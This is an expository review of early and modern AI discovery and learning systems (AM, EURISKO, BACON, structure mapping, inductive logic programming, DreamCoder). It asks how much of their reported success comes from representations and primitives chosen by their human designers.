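AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, provides much stronger evidence about credit. It began with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 heuristic rules that suggested which ideas to pursue. It had no concept of number at the start, but it went on to produce the natural numbers, multiplication, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat judged most of its other new concepts already known or worthless. One of them tested whether two things were equal and inserted the answer, true or false, into a set.

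Lenat at first credited AM's results to its heuristics. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published an audit of his thesis. The thesis presented AM as a simple loop that takes the most promising task from a list and applies the relevant rules. Ritchie and Hanna argued that this description did not account for the results. Some of the work seemed to happen in special procedures that the thesis did not explain, and Lenat seemed to have written some rules with a particular discovery in mind.

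The same issue of the journal contained a concession from the other side, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), which describes a "crucial and unique role of representation" in forming theories. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs and made new ones by altering the code. In Lisp, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the remainders are equal. Without the condition on the first items, the definition is true of any two lists of the same length. So deleting one clause, without understanding what it means, turns "equal" into "same size", the idea on which counting rests. In a language less close to mathematics, a random deletion would usually produce nonsense.

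EURISKO, AM's successor, provided a test of this explanation, though not a controlled one. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the same kinds of alteration almost always produced useless rules when applied to heuristics, each of which was a large lump of Lisp. He then designed a new language that spread a heuristic across dozens of labelled slots for such things as its conditions and actions. In that language, small changes of the same kinds usually gave something meaningful. But Lenat changed much else during the program's six years of development, and he says that the new language came to fit the subject partly by design and partly by evolution.

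Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that nobody had rigorously tested any explanation of AM's performance. Lenat had first pointed to the heuristics, then to the closeness of Lisp to mathematics, and later, with Edward Feigenbaum, to the machine's lack of everyday knowledge. Dietterich suspected that all three explanations were wrong. He hypothesized that AM's operations for building concepts generated a search space so dense in interesting mathematics that almost any search would find some. As evidence he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operators rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force, without altering the internal code of the starting concepts.

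Neither Lenat and Brown's account nor Dietterich's hypothesis gives the main credit for AM's results to its search. Under Dietterich's hypothesis, the credit goes to the person who chose the operations, while Lenat and Brown give much of it to McCarthy, who had built ties to the foundations of mathematics into Lisp. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM's apparent promise had not been borne out and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. AI systems now prove important new theorems, but they grew out of language models, not AM.

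EURISKO's best-known success was designing fleets for the war game Traveller, with which Lenat won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. According to LessWrong's page on the program, Lenat coded the game's rules and concepts himself, let EURISKO run overnight, checked it each morning, and occasionally removed errors or unpromising heuristics. He estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40. He gave no calculation for these figures, but few designers have tried to divide the credit this way.

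For decades nobody could check these programs against their descriptions, because Lenat said he had kept no copies. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame recounts how a note in Lenat's thesis about where AM was stored started the search in November 2023, and how the files turned up in Stanford's public archives. white-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* provides the AM files. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running the later program in Medley Interlisp, a maintained version of the kind of Lisp system Lenat used.

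The code makes the missing experiment possible, though the code alone does not settle the dispute. Someone could keep AM's concept-building operations, remove the heuristics, and count how many of the famous concepts still appear. Dietterich expected this version to need only polynomially more computation, which should be feasible today, since the original ran on a machine with 256k words of memory. A second run could keep the heuristics but store the concepts in a less convenient language.

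### BACON and Kepler's table

BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, looked for laws in numerical data. Its most famous result was Kepler's third law, that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of the time it takes to go round. If two columns of numbers rise together, BACON tries their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. It stops when a column is constant. With simplified figures for three planets, the steps look like this:

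| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the ratio by D. It then multiplies the two newest columns, D/P and D²/P.

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had done the hard part by choosing the representation. BACON received only the two relevant columns. Counting the possible formulas supports their objection. If the law is a power of D times a power of P, with whole-number powers from −3 to 3, there are only 24 candidates, counting a formula and its reciprocal as one. A program could try them all without any of BACON's rules. Even with ten columns, there would be at most 1,080 candidates, so picking the right columns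 from a modest table is not very hard either. The difficulty is in having distance from the Sun as a column at all, since no one can observe it directly.

In 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers represented. Four found the law and a fifth came very close. Qin and Simon took this as evidence that scientific discovery uses ordinary problem solving of the kind BACON carries out. But it also shows that much of the difficulty is gone once the table exists, because people who knew nothing about the source of the numbers could find the law. No group started from raw observations of the sky, so the experiment didn't measure how much harder that would have been.

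The charge is somewhat weaker for this law because Kepler also started with a rough version of the table. Copernicus had published relative distances in 1543, astronomers had known the periods since antiquity, and Kepler was already looking for a rule to connect them in 1596, though he did not find it until 1618. BACON's designers supplied cleaner numbers and the general form of the answer. The critics were right that BACON's success reveals little about how anyone arrives at such a table, and its rules deserve credit only for a short search within it.

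### The dispute over analogy

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter made the same charge against the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program by Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner that finds analogies. SME receives two descriptions written as logical statements, for instance that the Sun attracts a planet and that a nucleus attracts an electron. It pairs statements that use the same relation and matches their objects accordingly. It then joins compatible pairs into larger mappings and ranks a mapping higher when relations such as "cause" tie many of its statements together. It also carries over any statement that one side has and the other lacks.

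Whoever writes the two descriptions decides to put "attracts" in both and leaves out nearly everything else that is true of the solar system. If one description used "attracts" and the other "pulls", SME's basic matching rule would miss the pair. The critics thought that building a suitable description was most of what people do when they see an analogy, and that it could not be separated from matching. They preferred Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell for puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does mrrjjj change to?" Copycat determines as it runs whether to treat "jjj" as three letters or as one group of length three.

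In their 1998 reply, Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues pointed out that Copycat depended on hand-built concepts for a single micro-world of letters, whereas the same SME program worked on descriptions from many subjects, including descriptions that other programs had produced. They also argued that a separate matching step could alternate with a step that revises the descriptions.

Both sides were partly right, but about different results. The critics showed that SME's success with the atom and the solar system is no evidence that it could have noticed the analogy. The reply gives good reason to think its matching method works across subjects once it has the descriptions. A stricter test would have one person describe the solar system and another, who doesn't know about the comparison, describe the atom. Copycat shows that a program can build part of its own representation, but its programmers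 still chose the pieces.

### Brooks and the work of abstraction

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, extended the complaint to nearly all of AI in a 1991 essay. He argued that abstraction is the essence of intelligence and the hard part of the problem, and that researchers were doing it themselves, which left their programs little to do but search. A researcher might describe a chair to a program as an object that a person can sit or stand on. A real chair has many other properties, and someone has to work out which of them matter for a task such as reaching a banana.

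The monkey and bananas task, one of the eleven that GPS solved, illustrates his point. Newell traces it to the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with a chimpanzee called Sultan, who had to notice that he could climb on something in his surroundings. GPS started with a description that already listed a box among a few objects and climbing among a few permitted actions, so it didn't have to make that discovery.

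Brooks wanted researchers to build complete robots that sensed and acted in ordinary rooms. His own robots had layers of simple behaviours, with obstacle avoidance at the bottom and wandering or exploring above it, and no central description of the world. They could operate in offices that nobody had tidied for them. But people had designed each layer and chosen which sensor readings would trigger which action, so the robots avoided abstraction more than they automated it. Brooks identified where researchers' own work goes uncredited, but he didn't measure how much of it there is. He also argued that perception and movement are harder than reasoning because evolution took far longer to produce them. That is weaker evidence about how hard each is to engineer than about the order in which they evolved.

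Machine learning has since shown that programs can do some of the abstraction Brooks wanted them to do. By 2015, a single DeepMind program design was learning to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels and the score, without being given a list of objects. Brooks's criticism may still apply to some later systems.

### What small domains are good for

During the shift from power to generality that Newell describes, researchers turned to small made-up tasks to understand how commonsense reasoning could work at all. MIT's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* defends the blocks world as an experimental subject for similar reasons. McCarthy thought a domain should test whether a representation or a problem-solving mechanism is adequate. He liked a Soviet colleague's description of chess as the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient.

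By the mid-1970s many researchers had moved to practical tasks, and the old ones became known as "toy" tasks. Results on practical tasks are more likely to matter, but they don't show whether the program or its developers deserve the credit. DENDRAL, which works out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, did useful chemistry, but Lighthill used it as an example of a program that succeeded because its developers had stored as much detailed chemical knowledge in it as possible.

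Small domains are better for answering that question. Amarel could compare successive descriptions of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle because he could count every position in each. In SHRDLU's world of nine objects, an evaluator can list nearly everything the designer supplied, remove one item, and predict which sentences the program should no longer understand.

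## What does the record of inductive logic programming show?

Researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) have run several experiments, one of them on real scientific data, in which they kept the learner the same and changed the knowledge supplied to it.

### Grandparent from parent

When an ILP system learns "grandparent" from "parent", the number of rules it must consider depends on the language bias, the user's limits on the form of the rules. A loose bias might limit a rule to three variables and two conditions. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, derive a formula for the largest number of programs that such limits allow. With these limits, there are nine ways to write the conclusion, because each of the two places after "grandparent" can hold any of the three variables. There are also nine ways to write a condition with "parent", which gives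 45 choices of one or two conditions, and 9 × 45 = 405 rules. Many of these are useless or differ only in their variable names, but the learner has to exclude them somehow.

A metarule, which is a rule with blanks in place of the relation names, is a much stronger bias. Cropper and Tourret (2019), in *Logical reduction of metarules*, illustrate this with the "chain" metarule, "P(A, B) if Q(A, C) and R(C, B)", where A, B and C stand for people and P, Q and R for relations. If P is "grandparent" and "parent" is the only background relation, Q and R must both be "parent", which gives the correct rule and leaves the learner nothing to search. The user who picked this metarule already knew that the answer was a chain of two steps.

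| Background relations | Rules allowed by the size limits alone | Rules allowed by the chain metarule |
|---|---|---|
| parent | 405 | 1 |
| parent and nine others | 36,855 | 100 |

The background knowledge can also contain most of an answer. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates ILP with a learner that has to sort lists. Its background knowledge includes a relation that splits a list into the items above a chosen value and the rest, and another that joins two lists. An ILP system can build the sorting algorithm quicksort from these relations. But splitting the list around a chosen value is the central idea of quicksort, so the learner worked out how to use an idea the user had supplied.

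### Predicting which compounds cause mutations

In *Theories for mutagenicity*, Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996) conjectured that ILP would significantly outperform simpler methods in subjects where the data naturally have structure, because nobody can list every relevant structural feature in advance. They tested this in chemistry, where a molecule is a set of atoms joined by bonds. The task was to predict which of 230 nitroaromatic compounds, a family found in car exhaust, are mutagenic; 138 were and 92 were not.

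Chemists had already analysed the compounds by linear regression on four features. Two described the whole molecule: log P, which measures how readily it dissolves in an oily solvent rather than water, and the energy of one of its electron orbitals. The other two described its structure, one marking compounds with three or more fused rings and the other marking five compounds called acenthrylenes, which were much less active than expected "for some unknown reason". Regression worked for 188 of the compounds but did poorly on the other 42, so Srinivasan and colleagues reported the two groups separately.

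They also listed three objections that a critic could raise if the ILP program won, and tried to meet each of them:

- The rival methods had unsuitable features. They gave the rivals the features that experienced chemists had chosen.
- The background knowledge somehow "gave" the ILP program the answer. They started it with very sparse knowledge, added more, and compared the scores at each step.
- The rivals were not the best of their kind, or had bad settings. They used established methods that needed little or no tuning by hand.

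The ILP program was Progol, and it received structural knowledge at two levels. At the lower level it had 12,203 facts about atoms and bonds, which a standard molecular modelling package had produced. The higher level added 1,433 facts about elementary chemical concepts, such as methyl groups, nitro groups, benzene rings and the ways in which three benzene rings can connect. At both levels Progol also had log P and the orbital energy. The rivals were linear regression, a neural network, and CART, which builds a tree of yes-or-no questions. The scores are the proportion of held-out compounds that each method classified correctly:

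| Method and knowledge | 188 compounds | 42 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, four features | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, four features | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| CART, four features | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Progol, atoms and bonds | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Progol, atoms, bonds and chemical concepts | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Linear regression, without the two structural features | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, without the two structural features | 0.86 | 0.64 |
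| CART, without the two structural features | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Always guessing the larger class | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On the 188 compounds, the chemical concepts raised Progol's score from 0.82 to 0.88, or by about eleven compounds. These concepts are all defined in terms of atoms and bonds, so they added no new information about the molecules, and the gain came entirely from a more convenient vocabulary. The language bias may be part of the reason. Srinivasan and colleagues limited Progol's rules to four literals, the separate statements that make up a rule. A benzene ring has six bonds, so no single rule could describe one from the bonds alone.

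Even the lower level contained some chemical knowledge, because the modelling package had sorted atoms into 233 types, most of them kinds of carbon, and marked which bonds were aromatic before Progol started.

Progol's rivals also had help from the two structural features, which the chemists had designed for the same 230 compounds, including those the experiment later held out for testing. Without these features, the rivals' accuracy fell by three to six points on the 188 compounds. CART then scored 0.82, the same as Progol with atoms and bonds. On the 42 compounds, both scored 0.83. So giving Progol the atoms and bonds did not make it any more accurate than a decision tree given only two numbers about each molecule.

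Srinivasan and colleagues therefore withdrew the strong form of the conjecture and claimed only that ILP with modest background knowledge would perform comparably to feature-based methods. This is a fair reading of their table. Progol did beat regression on the 42 compounds, correctly predicting every compound that regression did plus seven more, but the sample is small and CART did equally well. On the 188 compounds, regression, the neural network, CART and the better-informed Progol were all right about the same 153 and all wrong about the same nine, so the choice of method affected only the other 26.

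Progol can be credited more clearly with its rules, because people had supplied the vocabulary for them but not the rules themselves. For the 42 compounds, it produced a single rule describing a double bond attached to a five-membered aromatic ring, and Srinivasan and colleagues presented this as a new warning sign for mutagenicity. It also did without the special feature for acenthrylenes, instead placing them in a wider class of compounds that have a five-membered ring and an orbital energy below a certain threshold.

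### From Progol to Popper

The user of an early ILP system had to describe the expected answer in some detail, and later systems reduced this burden. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, make the change easy to see, because they set out what three kinds of system need for the same task. The learner has to define "even" from two relations, one true only of zero and one that links each number to the next. Three rules are enough:

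- Zero is even.
- A number is even if it comes two after an even number.
- One number comes two after another if it is the successor of the other's successor.

"Two after" is not in the background knowledge, so the learner has to invent it as a helper.

| System | What the user writes for this task | What the learner still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Progol and others that use mode declarations | seven declarations, which name every relation that may appear in a rule, the helper included, and which of its arguments are inputs | which relations to combine, and how |
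| Metagol | three metarules | which relation goes into each blank |
| Differentiable ILP | three templates, which fix the number of extra variables in each rule and whether it may use relations still under definition | which relations to combine, and how their variables connect |

The three metarules for Metagol are the three rules above with the names removed. The second, for example, is "P(A) if Q(B, A) and P(B)", which is already recursive, meaning that the rule refers to itself. Metagol fills in the missing names while trying to prove the examples, so it had very little to fill in on this task.

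Differentiable ILP, Evans and Grefenstette's system, gives every candidate rule a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Its templates restrict the possible programs less than metarules do. In a worked example with one background relation, the template for a simple rule allows eight candidates and the template for a recursive rule allows 58. That makes 8 × 58 = 464 possible programs, whereas two metarules in the shape of the solution would leave essentially one.

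This comparison comes from the designers of one of the systems and omits an advantage of Metagol. Cropper and Morel note that Metagol invents helper relations automatically, whereas the user of differentiable ILP must specify in advance how many arguments each helper takes.

Such differences make the scores hard to compare. Differentiable ILP solved all 20 of Evans and Grefenstette's small test tasks and Metagol solved 17, but Evans and Grefenstette warn that the two systems needed different templates. Metagol failed three tasks because a recursive metarule made it loop when the data contained a cycle, so those failures were due at least partly to the bias rather than the search. Differentiable ILP's 20 successes include "Fizz", which asks for the multiples of three, even though only 10 percent of its runs on that task found a rule that held for new numbers.

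Evans and Grefenstette accept the common complaint that much of the difficult work can lie in writing the template, and they call the need for templates "the key weakness in existing ILP systems, ours included". They also tried to do without hand-written templates by having a program list all possible templates, starting with the smallest, and running them in batches on a large cluster of machines. This worked, but only with what they describe as a massive amount of computation, which suggests how much computation a good template saves.

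Cropper and Morel's system Popper needs no mode declarations or metarules. The user states which relations may appear in a rule's conclusion and which in its conditions, and sets limits on size. Popper then generates a program, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to rule out other programs.

If the task is to find the last item of a list, for instance, Popper might first try "the last item is the first item". This covers none of the positive examples, so Popper discards every program that only adds conditions to it. It then tries "the last item is the second item". For the list e, m, m, a this wrongly gives m, so Popper discards every program that covers at least as much. In Cropper and Morel's illustration it soon finds "reverse the list and take the first item", but it can do so only because the user had included a relation that reverses lists.

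To test what Popper's method contributes, Cropper and Morel compared it with a version that had the same background knowledge and limits but could not learn from failures. The task was to work out which buttons a player must press to win. With 20 buttons and one minute per task, the reduced version never got beyond three required buttons, and with 200 it managed only one. Popper found all ten in both cases. Because the two versions had the same search space, the difference comes from the search method. Varying the method while keeping the representation fixed is one half of the general design of crossing methods with representations.

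Popper's lead over other systems is harder to interpret. In a second experiment, about moving a robot across a grid, another ILP system, ILASP, solved none of the tasks when they were written in the notation that the other systems used. Cropper and Morel asked ILASP's developer to help them write a more suitable one. For the buttons experiment, he suggested a formulation much better suited to ILASP, but they did not use it because some of the other systems could not handle it. Cropper and Morel warn readers not to conclude from their results that one system is better than another.

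Between 1996 and 2020, users came to specify much less about the form of the answer. They still chose the background relations by hand, and this choice can matter as much as a metarule, as when "reverse" is supplied for the task of finding the last item in a list.

### Learning the supplied knowledge instead

One remedy is to let the learner add to its own background knowledge. In the grandparent example, if the user supplies "mother" and "father" but not "parent", the learner can invent a helper relation that holds whenever either of them does, then chain it with itself to define "grandparent". Differentiable ILP found this solution in 96.5 percent of its runs, after Evans and Grefenstette had set it to use one helper with two arguments.

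Helper relations can also be reused in later tasks. While learning "Fizz", the multiples of three, differentiable ILP invented relations for "two more" and "three more". Evans and Grefenstette then supplied these as background knowledge for "Buzz", the multiples of five, so the learner only had to combine them. Although the learner had invented both relations itself, people had chosen to teach it Fizz before Buzz.

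A system that Dianhuan Lin and colleagues published in 2014 made more of these decisions itself. According to Cropper and Dumančić, it identified the easier tasks in a set of text-editing tasks, learned programs for them, and reused those programs on the harder ones. It built up a hierarchy in which each program relied on simpler ones.

Researchers have made less progress with the language bias. Cropper and Dumančić mention some work on learning mode declarations but still regard choosing suitable ones as a major challenge. For metarules, the main approach has been to look for a small set that works for every task of a certain type, so that the user no longer needs to know what form the answer takes.

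Some metarules make others redundant, so logic can help here. Earlier work had removed any metarule that follows logically from the rest, but Cropper and Tourret showed that this removes too much. "P(A, B) if Q(A, B) and R(A)" follows from the shorter "P(A, B) if Q(A, B)", since adding a condition never makes a true rule false. But without the longer metarule, a system cannot learn that a father is a parent who is male. They proposed dropping a metarule only if the system could build it by combining others. In tests with Metagol on three kinds of task, the resulting sets generally gave higher accuracy and shorter learning times than those from the older methods.

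A set of this kind is much better evidence of generality than metarules written for one task, because nobody chose it with a particular answer in mind. But Cropper and Morel note that no finite set of metarules is complete for one important class of programs, those whose relations all have one or two arguments. They therefore had to give Metagol an almost complete set.

A user who avoids the choice by supplying everything that could be relevant may make learning worse. Cropper and Dumančić cite several experiments, from 1995 onwards, in which too much irrelevant background knowledge had this effect, and another that found the same for irrelevant language bias. One reason is that unneeded relations increase the number of possible rules. In the grandparent table, nine of them multiply it by about 90.

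The Blumer bound, a result in learning theory, implies that if two search spaces both contain a correct program, a learner that searches the smaller one is likely to make fewer errors on new examples, because a larger space contains more wrong programs that happen to fit the training examples. A user who supplies exactly the right relations therefore improves a system's accuracy as well as its speed. Cropper and Dumančić describe the problem of too much background knowledge as under-researched.

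### The same learner with different representations

Hocquette and Cropper (2024) ran the reverse of the button experiment in *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis*. They kept the learner, Popper, and changed how they described its tasks.

Most systems for program synthesis treat an example as a single input and a single output, and look for a series of steps that turns one into the other. To turn "lion" into "laion", such a program takes the list apart, inserts an "a", and puts the list back together. Hocquette and Cropper broke each example into facts about single positions, so that position 1 of the input holds "l", position 2 holds "i", and so on. The program then consists of separate rules for the output:

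- Before position 2, the output has the same letter as the input.
- At position 2, the output has an "a".
- After position 2, the output has the input's letter from one position earlier.

If the insertion is at position 3 instead, the usual kind of program needs at least eight steps. The decomposed version still needs three rules, each with at most three literals, and the learner can find each rule separately.

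They used four collections of tasks. The first was the 400 training tasks from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each one, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The second was 18 kinds of task from 1D-ARC, a version with a single row of cells. The other two were 123 text-editing tasks and 250 tasks on lists of numbers.

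Three conventional representations served for comparison. One had relations for taking lists apart and building them up. Another added relations for looking up single elements, and the last came from earlier work on text editing. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when Popper had up to 60 minutes per task:

| Tasks | List relations | List relations with element look-up | Text-editing relations | Decomposed |
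|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D-ARC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| ARC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Text editing | 21 | 19 | 79 | 71 |
| Lists | 14 | 13 | 2 | 52 |

On 1D-ARC, the decomposed representation scored 59 percent after one minute and 69 percent after an hour. None of the others solved anything in that hour. The extra time helped the decomposed representation more on the lists, raising its score from 27 to 52 percent, but the best conventional representation rose only from 10 to 14 percent.

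Some of the rules Popper found are short. In one ARC task, the goal is to draw green lines between blue cells. Popper learned to keep the blue cells and to colour a cell green if it lies between two blue cells in the same row or column. No one had given it the concept of a line. It failed on a task that asks for the most common colour, because its background knowledge included no way to count.

The experiment nearly isolates the effect of the representation. Hocquette and Cropper say that they tried to provide similar relations throughout but that the biases still differ. For ARC, the decomposed version came with relations for the grid's height, width, middle row and middle column. The zeros also come from relations designed for lists and text, which are poorly suited to pictures. So we can't tell how much of the gain on ARC came from breaking up the examples and how much from the other differences.

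The learner also suited the new representation. Hocquette and Cropper chose Popper because it is good at learning programs made up of many independent rules, which their decomposition produces. A different learner might gain less from the new representation.

Decomposition did not give the best results on every task. In the text-editing row, the representation built for text scored 79 percent and the decomposed one 71, but the text representation scored 2 percent on lists. When Hocquette and Cropper gave the decomposed version some relations about the order of certain characters, its accuracy on text improved by 9 percent with a one-minute limit and by 4 percent with an hour.

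### Specialised systems on and off their own ground

Hocquette and Cropper also compared Popper, using the decomposed representation, with four systems designed for particular kinds of task. ARGA turns ARC pictures into graphs of objects and searches for a program built from 15 operators, such as rotating, mirroring or filling an object. BEN splits an example into objects, matches them up, and has separate hand-made features for pictures and for text. MetaBias, by Lin and colleagues, has 11 text operators, such as copying a word. HL (Hacker-Like) is meant to reproduce how people learn functions on lists.

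| Tasks | Popper, decomposed | ARGA | BEN | MetaBias | HL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D-ARC | 69 | 94 | no result | 0 | 0 |
| ARC | 22 | 12 | 25 (10 minutes) | 0 | 0 |
| Text editing | 71 | 0 | 85 (1 minute) | 26 | 0 |
| Lists | 52 | 0 | no result | 8 | 35 |

The time limit was 60 minutes except where the table gives another. With BEN's shorter limits, Popper scored 20 percent on ARC and 54 percent on text. BEN's designers could not share their code, so its figures come from their own publication, which used different hardware. Hocquette and Cropper treat these figures as indicative only.

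BEN depends on a function, written by hand for ARC, that finds the objects in a picture. Hocquette and Cropper report that without it BEN's accuracy on ARC falls from 25 percent to 6 percent, which would mean the function accounts for about three quarters of the score. The 6 percent figure needs checking, because their table of results gives the same score for BEN with a one-minute limit. If the figure comes from there, the shorter time may explain some or all of the fall. Other designers have gone further and written whole libraries of functions for ARC.

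The zeros in the table show how narrow the specialised systems are. ARGA, the best system on 1D-ARC, solved no text or list tasks. It assumes that the input and output have the same size, which alone rules out 188 of the 250 list tasks and 138 of the 400 ARC tasks. HL handles lists of numbers but cannot represent letters. Popper scored above zero on all four collections, so it is arguably the most general of the five, although ARGA and BEN beat it on some of the tasks they were built for.

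One of the list tasks is to reverse a list and add its length at both ends. People get it right less than a quarter of the time, and HL never did. With the decomposed representation, Popper solved it every time, using three rules. Popper's background knowledge had no relation for reversing a list. The second rule reverses the list by arithmetic, since each item's input and output positions always add up to the same number.

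Hocquette and Cropper supplied far less than the designers of the specialised systems, but they still adapted the background knowledge to each collection. They gave Popper a relation that switches letters between upper and lower case for the text tasks, and one that marks the end of the input for the text and list tasks.

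## How much do hand-chosen primitives explain in program synthesis?

In program synthesis, the list of primitives plays the same role as background relations in ILP. Designers have written such lists for single problems, data types and whole subjects. Some recent systems have no such list because a language model writes their programs in an ordinary programming language.

### From one problem at a time to one data type at a time

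Genetic programming keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each one on the examples, and breeds the next generation by altering and recombining the better ones. John Koza, whose 1992 book *Genetic Programming* made the method widely known, asked the user to choose a set of functions and inputs before every run. In one of his problems, an artificial ant must collect 89 pieces of food along a broken trail. The ant's programs could contain a step forward, a left turn, a right turn, a test for food in the next square, and two ways of running several actions in sequence.

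Another of Koza's problems was an 11-input multiplexer, a circuit in which three address lines select one of eight data lines. He supplied AND, OR, NOT and IF. "If A then B else C" is already a small multiplexer, with one address line and two data lines, and seven of them in a tree make the full circuit. Evolution therefore had to find the tree, but Koza had already supplied the part it is built from. He was open about such choices, and later proposed a ratio comparing the machine's contribution with the human's.

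As long as each researcher picked a new set of primitives for each problem, nobody could compare two systems' scores. In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published a suite of 29 problems from introductory programming courses. For each problem, they gave their own system, PushGP, all of its instructions for the data types involved, whether or not they were useful. Someone still had to decide which types a problem involved, and the suite included some hand-picked constants, such as the space and newline characters for a problem about replacing one with the other. Even so, this gave PushGP much less help than a function set chosen with the answer in mind.

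*Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) found 89 papers that had cited the suite by May 2021. That year Helmuth and Peter Kelly added a second suite of 25 harder problems, PSB2. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Across 54 papers, some system had solved all but three of the first suite's 29 problems. On PSB2, PushGP solved 13 of the 25 problems with one rule for choosing which programs reproduce, and 17 with a variant that scores programs on a changing sample of the examples. With the instructions held fixed, a gain like that is good evidence for the search method.

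### Two languages built for one subject

FlashFill, which Sumit Gulwani published in 2011 and Microsoft built into Excel, learns text-editing programs from examples. Each program joins pieces of text that are either fixed or copied from the input between two positions, such as the start and end of the first capital letter. To turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", a program joins the first capital, a full stop, the second capital and another full stop. The published language also has conditions and a restricted loop, but no arithmetic and no way to change a letter's case. A program could turn "03" into "March" only by storing that month as a special case.

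FlashFill's search method depends on the same design. It finds every way the language could have produced each piece of the output from the input, then keeps those that work for all the examples, rather than trying programs one by one. The search is fast because joining and cutting text are easy to run backwards, so FlashFill's speed comes from the language and the search together.

DeepCoder, which Matej Balog and colleagues published in 2016, works on lists of whole numbers. Its language has 15 functions, such as sort, reverse, sum and filter, and 19 small operations to plug into some of them, such as "add 1" or "is even". A neural network uses the examples to predict which of these 34 items the program contains, and the search tries the likely ones first. The language has no recursion, and users can't write new operations. "Keep the numbers above 5" is awkward because the only size tests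 compare with zero. A program could subtract 1 five times, keep the positive numbers, and add 1 five times, but that takes eleven steps, and the programs in the experiments had at most five.

DeepCoder also generated its test programs from this language, so every test task was guaranteed a short solution in it. The network made the search many times faster, but that speedup doesn't show how many tasks from elsewhere the 34 items could cover.

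### DreamCoder

In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) tried to replace the hand-made language and search with learned ones. Their system starts with a small library of primitives and typically 100 to 200 practice tasks, then repeats three phases.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder tries to solve the tasks by listing programs in order of probability and checking each against the examples. A neural network assigns the probabilities based on those examples.

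In the first sleep phase, called abstraction, DreamCoder looks for fragments that several solutions share and adds the best ones to its library as new primitives. Solutions may share an idea but no code, so it first rewrites them in equivalent forms. For example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. After rewriting, both share a part that applies some operation to each item, which programmers call "map". Together, the two programs have about 10^14 rewritings, which DreamCoder searches in minutes using a compact data structure. It adds a fragment only if this shortens the solutions by more than it lengthens the library.

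In the second sleep phase, dreaming, the neural network trains half on past solutions and half on new problems that DreamCoder makes up by combining library items at random. The made-up problems improve as the library does.

The two sleep phases change the number of candidate programs, b^d, in different ways. Abstraction shortens solutions, which reduces d, but adds items to choose from, which raises b. Dreaming steers the search away from unlikely items, which reduces the effective b.

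The clearest case is sorting. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, then used that to find the nth largest, and finally wrote a sorting program with five function calls. The same program has 32 calls when written with only the starting primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than 10^72 years to find it. DreamCoder took under ten minutes once it had learned the earlier functions. As a rough illustration, 20 starting primitives allow about 4 × 10^41 programs of 32 calls, while those 20 plus 20 learned functions allow about 10^8 programs of five calls.

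DreamCoder trained on 128 automatically generated text-editing tasks and was tested on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards. With the competition's larger allowance of an hour and eight processors, it solved 84.3 percent, against 82.4 percent for CVC4, the best entrant. The competition supplied a separate hand-made set of primitives for each problem, while DreamCoder used one library for all of them.

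### What the ablations found

The jump from 3.7 to 79.6 percent combines the effects of the library and the network. To separate them, Ellis and colleagues tested versions without one or the other, along with rival methods, including one that listed up to 400 million programs per task over 24 hours. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every subject. The gap was widest in drawing pictures and planning block towers, where no other version or method passed 60 percent and the full system came close to 100. Runs with deeper libraries also tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79), though this doesn't show which caused which.

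Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, adapted DreamCoder to the coloured grids of ARC and ran similar ablations, with different results. The network almost doubled the number of tasks solved, but the learned primitives added only a few. Sometimes they hurt performance, because the search favoured them over simpler primitives and produced longer programs that fitted the examples but failed on the test.

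The likely reason, as Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggest, is that the 77 primitives they started with left little to invent. Many were powerful, such as those that draw borders around objects, fill holes, simulate gravity, or pick out the rarest colour. An ablation of library learning therefore measures its value relative to the primitives the designers supplied, and a small effect may only mean that they supplied many powerful ones.

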